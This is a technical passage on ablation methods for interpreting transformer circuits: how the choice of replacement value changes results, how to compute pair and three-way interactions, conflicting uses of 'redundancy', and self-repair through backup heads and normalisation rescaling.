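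The clearest case of spoofing comes from a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With mean ablation of the entire model, the answers were right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. With resample ablation they were never right, because the replacement activations came from an athlete who plays a different sport. A circuit that contributed nothing would therefore score 33% with mean ablation and 0% with resample ablation.

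Miller and colleagues also examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every prompt. Zeroing this connection destroys the position information, but resampling replaces it with the same information. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. Earlier researchers had scored three automated search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, and none recovered it perfectly. When Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to individual connections and scored them against the resample-ablation circuit, all three recovered it perfectly.

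This case is the strongest evidence that a prompt set alone doesn't define a correct circuit, because researchers knew the whole program and still had to decide whether computing the position was part of the task.

Li and Janson found a similar pattern for IOI. Under mean, resample and matched-prompt ablation, automated searches found circuits with fewer connections and 84–85% lower loss than the hand-built one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. The hand-built circuit therefore looks reasonably good under optimal ablation, though it looks poor under the other three methods.

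More recent models show the same sensitivity. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models further so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections, and tests the resulting circuits with matched corrupted prompts. With mean ablation instead, the circuits for completing Python documentation in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while the one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Sensitivity seemed to grow with the number of connections removed, which makes sense if each replacement adds a little spoofing.

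The choice of corrupted input matters in patching experiments too. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2024) found that varying the corruption method and the metric could change which components appeared important.

### One head, opposite conclusions

In a small experiment on Gemma-2-2B, whether a head appeared to drive a feature depended on the ablation method. The researcher trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable features, and found a feature that responds to repeated words. The researcher then searched for the head that drives it, using 2,000 artificial sequences in which a word recurs. Zeroing head 3 in layer 12 cut the feature's activation by 57%, but mean-ablating the same head raised it by 7%. No other head in the layer changed the activation by more than about 14% under mean ablation.

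These figures come from a single run on one layer of one model, and they measure a feature's activation, not the model's answers. When the researcher ablated head 6 in the same experiment, a second feature's activation fell by about 30% under both methods, so the methods don't always conflict.

Mean ablation doesn't show that head 3 is irrelevant either, because the average came from the same sequences, all of which contained a repetition. If the head signals that a word has recurred, the average may still carry part of that signal. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over prompts without a repeated name, and a similar control would help here.

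### When zero and mean agree

If a component's average output is close to zero, zero and mean ablation are nearly the same. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, compared the two in seven models. They ablated the 1% of residual-stream entries that responded most to each of 67 grammatical phenomena. In five models, whose average activations were close to zero, the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL, whose averages often differed clearly from zero.

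The choice of replacement can matter even when the correlation is high. Zeroing the chosen entries lowered accuracy by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random entries. With mean ablation, the figures were 7.88% and 5.82%. The effect of removing the chosen entries was about the same with both methods, but the gap between chosen and random entries was roughly two thirds smaller with mean ablation.

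In other comparisons, the choice between zero and mean ablation made less difference. Li and Subramani ablated circuits of heads and MLPs in five models on six tasks. The accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97, and the main conclusions held with either one. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the five heads most important for grade-school maths problems in Llama-3.1-8B cut performance on those problems by 40.6% with zeroing and 36.3% with mean ablation. That gap is smaller than the variation between samples of the data.

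The choice of replacement doesn't always matter, but researchers need to check by comparing the methods directly. Bayat Makou and colleagues found an effect on subject–verb agreement that was significant with resample ablation but not with zero or mean ablation. When they tested the differences between methods, none remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Zeroing had lowered the circuits' accuracy to between 0.33 and 0.51, which left little room to detect an effect.

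### For and against zeroing

Park and colleagues defend zeroing as an "intentionally aggressive removal test". They study heads that appear when further training turns a language model into a reasoning model, and they want to find out what happens when a group of these heads is switched off completely. Their prompts are open-ended maths problems that vary in length, content and stage of reasoning. Because the prompts share no template, it is hard to define a typical output at a given position.

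A pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter model used mean ablation. Removing five reasoning heads lowered the model's score on a maths competition benchmark from about 60 to about 50. Removing five heads from the original model's circuit had nearly the same effect, so the test barely distinguished the reasoning heads from the original ones.

This is a weak reason to prefer zeroing, because the two groups may be about equally important, and producing larger differences doesn't make a method more accurate. Zeroing also didn't clearly show that the reasoning heads mattered more on this benchmark. In the main experiment, the score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the reasoning heads and to 53.0 without the original model's heads. Zeroing heads from a trivia circuit reduced it to 0, which looks more like a general breakdown than a loss of mathematical ability.

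Zeroing fits some questions exactly. For example, an engineer who wants to delete heads to make a model smaller needs to know how the model performs without them. Zeroing also measures the effect of the constant part of a head's output, which the other methods can miss. Miller and colleagues recommend it for researchers who want to include in the IOI circuit the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all.

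The main objection to zeroing a head, raised by Wang and colleagues, is that zero is an arbitrary value. Heads almost never output exactly zero during training, so the damage may come from giving later layers an unfamiliar input as much as from losing the head's information.

Mean ablation reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example of a head that writes +1 or −1, the mean is 0, which the head also never produces. Heimersheim and Nanda call mean ablation only "slightly more principled" than zeroing and generally recommend matched prompts. Resample ablation uses values that the head does produce, though they may be inconsistent with information about the current prompt elsewhere in the model.

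Park and colleagues accept most of this. They treat large damage from zeroing only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal, not as a measure of the heads' normal effect. Zeroing can also serve as a second check. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which selects heads for adapting models to less common languages, uses mean ablation first, then repeats the tests with zeros. Removing the selected heads still did damage, but the scores for keeping only those heads varied more.

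### What to state alongside the number

Running both zero and mean ablation on a head takes little compute. If zeroing does large damage and mean ablation does little, this suggests that the model relies on something in the head's output that is constant across the reference prompts. Large damage from both suggests that the model also relies on the part that varies between prompts. If resampling does much more damage than mean ablation, misleading information in the resampled activation may account for the difference. Some toolkits make such comparisons routine, and Mechanistic Validity's *A04 — Woodward Interventionism* describes a score for how much the methods' results differ.

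Readers can interpret the damage reported for an ablation only if they know what replaced the activation and where the replacement came from. For a mean, they need to know which prompts the researcher averaged over, how many there were, and whether the averaging was by position or template. For resampling, they need to know whether the other prompt was random or matched, and exactly how it differed from the original. For an optimal constant, they need to know the loss and the prompts used to fit it.

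The report also needs to give the metric, the order of averaging, the token positions, and whether the researcher replaced whole components or single connections. It should also say whether the code makes the replacement before or after W_O, since Huang found that this matters. "Removing head 9.9 lowered the logit difference by 1.2" omits these details. Someone else could repeat the experiment if the report instead said "Replacing head 9.9's result at the final position with its average over 100 three-name prompts, taken separately for each template, lowered the mean logit difference by 1.2."

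## Removing heads in pairs and triplets: redundancy, dependence and interaction

Single-head ablation can miss two heads that do the same job. Pair ablation removes both heads in the same run and compares the joint damage with the damage from removing each head alone. The difference is the interaction:

I(i,j) = D(i,j) − D(i) − D(j)

Suppose removing head i lowers the logit difference by 0.4, removing head j lowers it by 0.1, and removing both lowers it by 1.6. The interaction is 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.1, which is positive, so the joint damage is superadditive, meaning larger than the sum of the single damages. A negative interaction means the joint damage is subadditive, or smaller than the sum.

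The interaction is also how much removing one head changes the effect of removing the other. In the example, removing j has an effect of 0.1 when i is in place and 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 when i is already gone, a rise of 1.1. Swapping the two heads gives the same number, so the interaction doesn't show which comes first in the computation.

With three heads there is a further term, which comes from adding and subtracting the damages of all the smaller sets (inclusion and exclusion):

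I(i,j,k) = D(i,j,k) − D(i,j) − D(i,k) − D(j,k) + D(i) + D(j) + D(k)

The three-way interaction is the part of the triplet's damage that the single-head damages and the pair interactions don't predict. Computing it takes seven ablations. Some papers only compare the triplet's damage with the sum of the three single-head damages, which is simpler but mixes the pair interactions with the three-way one.

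### Small circuits with known answers

Hypothetical circuits illustrate the patterns to expect from ablation. Each one adds 1 point to the logit difference when it works and nothing when it fails.

If either of two heads is enough on its own, removing one does no damage and removing both does 1 point of damage, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. If the heads work in series, with the second using the first one's output, removing either head breaks the circuit and removing both does no further damage. The damage is 1 point in all three cases, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

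If any one of three heads is enough to perform the task, ablating one or two of them has no effect on performance, because at least one working head remains. Performance drops only when all three are ablated. Someone who tested the heads individually and in pairs, but not all together, would wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

| Circuit | One head removed | Two removed | Three removed | Pair interaction | Three-way interaction |
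|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two heads is enough | 0 | 1 | – | +1 | – |
| Two heads in series | 1 | 1 | – | −1 | – |
| Two heads that add 1 point each | 1 | 2 | – | 0 | – |
| Any one of three heads is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Three heads in series | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Any two of three heads are enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | −2 |

The three-way interaction is 1 both for three heads in series (1 − 3 + 3) and for three heads that can replace each other (1 − 0 + 0), so it is hard to interpret without the pair interactions.

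Heads in real models rarely have all-or-nothing effects, but the same arithmetic works for partial ones. In the earlier example, head A adds 0.2 directly and feeds a later head, whose contribution drops from 2.0 to 0.4 without A. Removing A lowers the total by 1.8, removing the later head lowers it by 2.0, and removing both lowers it by 2.2. The interaction is −1.6, and its magnitude is the part of the later head's contribution that depends on A.

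### Two opposite meanings of "redundancy"

Two heads are redundant in the everyday sense if either can do the job without the other. Ablating both heads then does superadditive damage, meaning more than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. Several papers instead use "redundancy" for subadditive damage, which results from ablating heads that work in series.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, use the everyday sense. When every other head is in place, their interaction score has the opposite sign to I(i,j), so their "synergy" is subadditive damage and their "redundancy" is superadditive damage. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* also uses "redundancy" for a superadditive result, in which removing the four heads together did much more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone.

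The sycophancy study *Gotta Catch them all* uses the reverse convention. It divides the joint damage by the sum of the single damages, and calls a pair synergistic if the ratio is above 1 and redundant if it is below 1. It describes the redundant heads as backups that compensate for one another, but backups would have a ratio above 1, because most of the damage appears only when both heads are removed. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, uses the same convention.

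| Study | Joint damage above the sum | Joint damage below the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Aghilar and colleagues | Redundancy | Synergy |
| *Spectral Probe-Circuits* | Redundancy | Not discussed |
| *Gotta Catch them all* | Synergy | Redundancy |
| Kendiukhov | Synergy | Redundancy |

The confusion may come from mixing up the gains from restoring heads with the damage from removing them. If two interchangeable heads are both missing, restoring either one gains 1 point, and restoring both also gains 1 point, which is less than the 2 points you get by adding the separate gains. Restoring redundant heads therefore gives subadditive gains, while removing them does superadditive damage. The rule "less than the sum means redundant" works only for gains.

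"Superadditive" and "subadditive" avoid the problem, because they describe the measurement without suggesting a mechanism.

### Pairs of heads in the IOI circuit

Aghilar and colleagues picked ten heads from five roles in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit and mean-ablated all 1,024 subsets of them on five samples of 30 prompts. This let them measure the interaction of each of the 45 pairs in 256 contexts, one for each combination of the other eight heads being intact or ablated. A pair's redundancy score is its largest superadditive value in any context, and its synergy score is its largest subadditive value, so the same pair can score on both.

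Two of the results fit the heads' published roles well. Duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5 both signal that "John" occurs twice, by separate routes, so one of them might be enough. This pair had a redundancy score of 0.226 points of logit difference and a synergy score of zero. The S-inhibition heads use the signal from heads like 5.5. Pairs of 5.5 with an S-inhibition head had an average synergy score of 0.383 and almost no redundancy (0.003), as expected for heads in series.

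Heads with the same role are a less tidy case. The researchers predicted that redundancy would dominate among the name movers and among the S-inhibition heads, and they report that it did. Their own averages show the opposite:

| Pairs | Synergy, 10 heads | Redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
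| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |

The 26-head columns come from a larger run that included 23 heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit. In that run, pairs of heads with the same role had nearly equal synergy and redundancy scores. The result for duplicate-token and induction heads, which was clear for one pair, was mixed across twelve pairs. Only the dependence between induction and S-inhibition heads was clear in both runs.

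These scores are not values of I(i,j), which describes the intact model. The largest of 256 values may come from an unusual context in which most of the circuit is missing. Putting head 9.6 back into the ten-head circuit changed the logit difference by between −1.214 and +0.191, depending on which other heads were present.

In the larger run, pairs of a negative name mover and an S-inhibition head also gave a superadditive result, with the redundancy score exceeding the synergy score by 0.877 on average. This can't be redundancy in the usual sense, because the heads are not substitutes. S-inhibition heads help the model get the answer right, while negative name movers work against it.

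Heads in series can produce a positive interaction if the later one is harmful. Suppose the S-inhibition heads steer both the name movers, which add 5 points to the logit difference, and the negative name movers, which subtract 1.5, leaving 3.5. Removing the S-inhibition heads lowers the logit difference to 0, so the damage is 3.5. Removing the negative name movers raises it to 5, so the damage is −1.5. Removing both lowers it to 0, so the damage is again 3.5. The interaction is 3.5 − (3.5 − 1.5) = +1.5, although neither group of heads can replace the other. This may or may not be what happens in GPT-2 small, but it shows that a positive interaction is not enough to identify a backup.

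### Interactions that come from the metric

Effects that add up on one scale can look like an interaction on another. Suppose the logit difference between the right and wrong answers is 3.5 on every prompt, and each of four heads independently contributes 1. Removing any one head lowers the difference to 2.5, so accuracy stays at 100%. Removing all four lowers it by 4, the sum of their individual effects, to −0.5, so accuracy falls to 0%.

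This matters for *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, which measured accuracy. Removing the four heads together lowered it by 0.326 more than the four single drops combined. The heads may be able to replace one another, or the separate losses may add up until the model starts getting answers wrong. The experiment tested only the four single heads and the full set, five of the 15 possible subsets, so the extra drop could come from one pair, several pairs or a larger group. Removing all 16 heads in the layer lowered accuracy to 0.129, only slightly below the 0.151 left after removing the four.

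Logits have a milder version of the problem, because the model normalises the residual stream before computing them. In the earlier example of two heads that each write 2 in the answer's direction, the normalised value was 0.97 with both heads, 0.89 with one and 0 with neither. Removing either head alone therefore lowers the value by 0.08, while removing both lowers it by 0.97. This is a strongly positive interaction, although no other part of the model has changed what it does.

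In the sycophancy study, researchers zeroed pairs of heads in Gemma-2-9B-it while the model played a character who agrees with people to keep the peace. They measured damage as KL divergence, which is how far the ablation moves next-token probabilities from the intact model's. KL divergence is never negative and counts every change in those probabilities as damage, whether or not it makes the model more sycophantic.

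| Heads removed (layer.head) | Sum of single damages | Joint damage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 1.74 |
| 26.6 and 22.9 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 1.51 |
| 26.6 and 22.3 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 1.43 |
| 22.9 and 18.5 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.28 |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.24 |
| 22.3 and 18.5 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.16 |

*Gotta Catch them all* calls the last three pairs strongly redundant. Their ratios are below 0.5, so removing both heads did less damage than removing the more important one alone. Heads that oppose each other can produce this result. If one raises a word's logit by 1 and the other lowers it by 1, removing either changes the probabilities, but removing both leaves them as they were. Interchangeable heads can't explain it, because their ratio is above 1. Heads in series can't either, because removing both does at least as much damage as removing the more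 important one.

The ratios above 1 don't require an interaction either. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. If two heads have the same effect on the logits, removing both doubles the change and quadruples the divergence, so the ratio is 4/2 = 2. If their effects are unrelated, the ratio is 1, and if they cancel exactly, it is 0. In all three cases, the effects on the logits add up without any interaction. The six measured ratios all fall between 0 and 2, so they may reflect only how similar the two heads' effects are in each pair. Repeating the test with a signed metric, such as the logit difference between an agreeing and a disagreeing reply, could settle this.

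The same study found a ratio of 0.18 for a group of six heads and 0.96 for a group of ten. Even removing all ten heads together had only 4.4% of the effect of removing their layers' whole output, so all of these interactions are between small effects.

### Triplets in a single-cell model

Kendiukhov measured all seven ablations for each of eight triplets in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells instead of text. The triplets were made up of features learned by a sparse autoencoder, not heads. Seven of the triplets each came from a single biological pathway, and one combined two pathways. For each triplet, Kendiukhov ran 200 cells through the model and recorded how features in a later layer changed.

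The joint effect averaged 0.74 times the sum of the single effects for pairs and 0.59 times the sum for triplets. Of 5,000 cases, 4,703 were subadditive, 290 were additive and 7 were superadditive. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy deepens as more features are removed, and that the model has no logic gates that require several of these features at once.

The data don't support either conclusion. A gate that needs all its inputs fails as soon as one is missing, so removing more inputs does no further damage. Its ratio would be 0.50 for pairs and 0.33 for triplets, which is also subadditive. The near-absence of superadditive cases is evidence against interchangeable features, but gates that need several features remain quite possible.

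There is also a positive three-way interaction, which the falling ratio doesn't show. If removing each feature alone does 1 unit of damage, a ratio of 0.74 gives 1.48 for a pair, and a ratio of 0.59 gives 1.77 for the triplet. The three-way interaction is then 1.77 − 3 × 1.48 + 3 = +0.33. Removing the triplet does less damage than the 3 units expected from adding the single-feature effects, but more than the 1.44 expected when pairwise interactions are included.

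The subadditivity may come from the metric. Elsewhere in the paper, Kendiukhov measures effects with Cohen's d, which divides an average change by a standard deviation. When two equal, uncorrelated effects add up, the average doubles but the standard deviation grows only by a factor of √2. If the triplet experiment also used Cohen's d, with the standard deviation of the changes as the divisor, additive effects would give ratios of 1/√2 = 0.71 for pairs and 1/√3 = 0.58 for triplets, close to the measured 0.74 and 0.59. The undivided average changes would show whether any subadditivity remains.

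### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe similar patterns as logic gates. They work with edges, the connections from one component (the sender) to another (the receiver). In an OR gate, the receiver works if any sender is active; in an AND gate, it works only if all of them are; and in an ADDER gate, each sender contributes separately.

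| Gate with two senders | Damage from removing one | Damage from removing both | Interaction | Gain from restoring one when both are missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The last column shows how to distinguish the gates without testing pairs. Corrupting a single edge in a clean run (noising) reveals only AND and ADDER gates, while restoring a single edge in a corrupted run (denoising) reveals only OR and ADDER gates. Chen and colleagues therefore search for a circuit in both directions. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

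They checked the labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same receiver, 30 times for each receiver. Removing two AND edges changed the output about as much as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges changed it clearly more than removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect, but this partly follows from the method, since the noising search had already failed to select those edges. The comparisons between one and two edges are a better test of the labels.

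The labels depend on how many edges each search keeps. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, some ADDER edges will appear only in the noising circuit, and the method will mislabel them as AND. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by giving both circuits about the same number of edges.

Both searches miss some gates. If a receiver needs any two of three senders, removing one sender does no damage, and restoring one sender to a fully corrupted run recovers nothing. Finding this gate requires testing two or more edges at a time.

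Pair tests can similarly miss interactions when they start with every component corrupted and restore one or two at a time. Aghilar and colleagues prove this for a predictor that outputs 1 if an odd number of its three inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. If all three inputs start out random, restoring any one or two gains nothing, because knowing them doesn't help in guessing the output. The pair terms of several standard interaction measures are also exactly zero. Starting from the intact predictor avoids the problem, because randomising any single input reduces its accuracy to chance. The reverse is true of the circuit in which any one of three heads is enough. Removing heads there has no effect until all three are gone, but restoring a single head recovers the behaviour.

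An interaction between two heads also doesn't directly identify a gate. Ablating two heads that feed an AND gate causes the same damage as ablating two heads in series, so a negative interaction doesn't show whether one head feeds the other or both feed a third component. Path patching can distinguish these cases. A head can send information to many receivers, and its edges may belong to an OR gate at one receiver and an AND gate at another, but pair ablation measures only the combined effect across receivers.

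### Too many combinations to test

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triplets. Aghilar and colleagues' ten-head experiment took about 21 minutes on a single CPU, or roughly 240 ablations a minute with 30 prompts each. At that rate, testing all the pairs would take about 40 minutes and all the triplets about 33 hours. Exhaustive testing is therefore practical for GPT-2 small, at least with few prompts. A three-billion-parameter model with 576 heads has 165,600 pairs and 31.7 million triplets. Testing those triplets would take 90 days at the same rate, but each run also needs about 24 times as much computation.

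Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small at a 5% significance threshold would flag about 515 pairs even if no heads interacted, and testing every triplet would flag about 24,000. Interaction estimates are also noisier than estimates of the damage from removing one head, because a pair interaction combines four measured averages and a three-way interaction combines eight. Using the same prompts for every ablation reduces this noise, because much of the variation between prompts cancels.

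Most researchers therefore choose a few candidates first. The simplest way is to rank the heads by the effect of removing each one alone. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, kept ten heads for each task, which left only 45 pairs and 120 triplets to test. Another option is to measure a designed sample of larger subsets.

Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone is a poor way to find backups, because if two heads are fully interchangeable, removing either has no effect and both are missed. Removing a known set of heads and then ranking the rest again finds some of these backups.

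Using gradients is even faster but has the same weakness. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) studied single columns of MLP weight matrices in medical language models, including one model with 663,552 such columns. They used gradients to estimate the effect of altering each column, tested the top 256 per layer directly, and then altered up to 32 of the strongest together. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, and there may be no effect if another component already supplies the same signal. The component is then dropped before the direct tests. Chen and colleagues report that gradient-based noising searches find no OR edges.

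Researchers can also choose heads by their behaviour. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* looks for heads whose output varies a lot between prompts, then keeps those that attend to the positions the task requires. This method can find interchangeable heads because it doesn't rely on the damage from removing one head at a time, but it misses heads that contribute through an unexpected attention pattern. The result also depends on the cutoff. In Pythia 1B, the standard cutoff for copying heads selected three heads, which accounted for 94% of the effect, while a looser one selected six and captured the rest.

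A fourth method uses only the model's weights. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (not the Wang of the IOI study), scored the match between the directions each component writes to and those later components read from. Grouping the strongly connected heads of GPT-2 small gave five communities. One had 30 heads, including all five of the model's known induction heads. Mean-ablating these five reduced the model's ability to copy repeated random text by 60.8%. Mean-ablating the whole community reduced it by 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets matched by layer.

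A search limited to the known induction heads would therefore have missed about a third of the effect. Wang reports that the other 25 heads have almost no effect individually and concludes that they carry redundant machinery. But 25 small independent contributions could also add up to the missing 34 percentage points. Ablating only those 25 heads would help distinguish the two explanations. If this destroyed about 34% of the copying ability, the effects of the two groups would be additive. A much smaller loss would suggest that the 25 heads act mainly as backups, and a much larger one would suggest that the two groups depend on each other.

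## Backup heads and self-repair

In self-repair, later components behave differently after an ablation and partly restore the model's output. This can make an important head look unimportant. One possible cause is a backup head, which affects the output more once another head is ablated.

An ablation may do little damage for any of three reasons. Two heads may always do the same job in parallel, as when both signal that "John" occurs twice and a later head needs only one signal. A dormant head, which normally contributes little, may contribute more once another head is ablated. Or every other head may behave as before while the final normalisation step scales up what remains in the residual stream.

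| Hidden cause | What happens after the removal | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel heads, always active | The other head's output stays the same, but the model now depends on it | Remove both heads |
| Dormant head | The other head's output changes and makes up for part of the loss | Hold that output at its intact value and measure again |
| Rescaling | The normalisation divides by a smaller number | Keep the intact model's divisor |

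Pair ablation can't distinguish these causes, because all of them can produce superadditive damage. Researchers also have to examine what the remaining components do after the removal.

### The backup name movers in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They knocked out all three name movers at once, expecting the model to fail the IOI task, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then searched again for heads that directly affect the logits and labelled the eight strongest as backup name movers.

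In the intact model, four of these eight heads closely resemble name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly attends to the first "John" and copies it, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. The "backup" label therefore describes how the heads were found more than a shared function.

Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, can't be dormant in the strict sense. They are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and one layer before name mover 10.0. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so removing the name movers can't change what 9.0 and 9.7 write. Their effect on the answer can grow only if later components or the normalisation process the same output differently.

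To justify including heads that do so little in the intact model, Wang and colleagues used a conditional test. For each head v, they looked for a set K of other heads to remove first, and then measured how much removing v as well changed the circuit's score:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

Here F is the average logit difference and C is the circuit. With a suitable K, every head changed the score by at least 1% of the full model's logit difference. This shows that each head matters in some damaged version of the circuit, but not that the intact model relies on that head.

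The researchers suggested that backup heads come from dropout, which randomly zeroes activations during training and so trains the model to work without any one part.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair, which they named the Hydra effect, in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

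The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts. They then compared every later layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit before and after the replacement. In one example, replacing attention layer 18's output made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the contributions of the other attention layers barely changed.

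Late MLPs also compensated, but differently. In the intact model, they lower the logit of the most likely token, an effect the paper calls erasure. When an attention layer that promotes this token is ablated, the MLPs lower its logit less.

In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer directly adds 2 points, removing it would lower the logit by only about 0.6. The direct effect and the compensation matched most closely at layer 23 of 32, with 92% of the variance explained. Almost all of the compensation there came from weaker erasure. The name "Hydra effect" is misleading for such layers, because no other head replaces the layer's lost contribution.

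It is unclear why training would produce this behaviour, since nobody removes layers from a model in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components, which would favour robustness, but they didn't test this.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Whole layers are a coarse unit, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore resample-ablated single heads on the Pile, a large collection of training text. They tested models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families with up to 7 billion parameters, and defined

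self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, the compensation exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the head. For some heads, the direct effect on a token was not clearly related to the damage from ablation. A fixed correction, such as doubling the measured damage, therefore could not recover the heads' direct effects.

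Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is a smaller problem for finding circuits than it seems. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when self-repair hides part of their effect. Borderline heads are harder to classify, and on a narrow task self-repair may hide nearly all of a head's effect, as it did for the name movers.

#### Rescaling

Some self-repair involves no response from any head or MLP. Removing a head can shorten the residual stream and so lower the final normalisation's divisor from S to S′. For a head with no other downstream effects, the logit changes by

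Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head directly adds 0.5 to it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect. The same rescaling adds only 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.5, so the effect is smaller for metrics with small values.

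The reference value affects the size of this change. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The divisor decreased on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zeroing. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or keeping the normalisation fixed.

The paper estimates that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, but this figure is only a rough guide. To limit the influence of extreme values, the average counts shares below 0% as 0% and shares above 100% as 100%. If the true share were 200% on half of the tokens and −200% on the rest, the true average would be zero, but this method would give 50%. The paper also describes the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a model recovers 60% of a head's direct effect and half of that recovery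 comes from rescaling, then rescaling makes up for 30% of the direct effect but accounts for 50% of the self-repair.

#### Neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda traced MLP erasure to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 point to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3 instead of 1. The self-repair is the difference, 0.7.

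A few neurons often account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most compensating neuron made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. However, which neurons compensate depends on the text. When the researchers ablated a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most compensating on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly in ways that partly cancelled out, so the top few don't fully explain the effect.

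#### Several heads able to do the same job

A more speculative explanation is the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer's update tends to improve the prediction in the residual stream. Several heads may be able to move a name to the output. The earliest one does so, leaving later heads nothing to correct. If a researcher ablates the earliest head, the error remains and a later head corrects it.

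The backup name movers fit this account. Rushing and Nanda found that these heads also move names in ordinary text, so they don't act only when another head fails. The heads also began to move names on the IOI task when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers read. But previous-token and induction heads didn't seem to be repaired, so the hypothesis may hold for only some tasks. The researchers also warn that some self-repair may be a side effect of putting the model in states that never arise naturally.

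### Conditional co-ablation

Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned the search for backups into a general procedure. The researcher first supplies a primary set, meaning heads already known to do the job. The method then measures how much each remaining head's ablation effect grows when the primary set is gone. For IOI, the primary set is the three name movers, and the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small are the candidates:

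1. Run the intact model and save its logits.
2. Zero each candidate alone and record how the logits change.
3. Zero the three name movers together and save the new logits.
4. Zero each candidate as well, and record how the logits change from step 3.
5. Convert both changes into a single size, and subtract the size from step 2 from the size in step 4.

The size of a change is

E = average over prompts of Σₜ pₜ (vₜ − v̄)²

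where vₜ is the change in token t's logit, pₜ is that token's probability in the intact model, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. An equal change to every logit has size zero, since it wouldn't alter the model's predictions.

Suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only possible answers, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With the name movers in place, zeroing a candidate head lowers the logit for "Mary" by 0.1, so E is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.0016. With the name movers gone, zeroing it lowers that logit by 0.6, so E is 0.0576. The candidate's score is 0.0576 − 0.0016 = 0.056. A head with the same effect in both cases scores zero.

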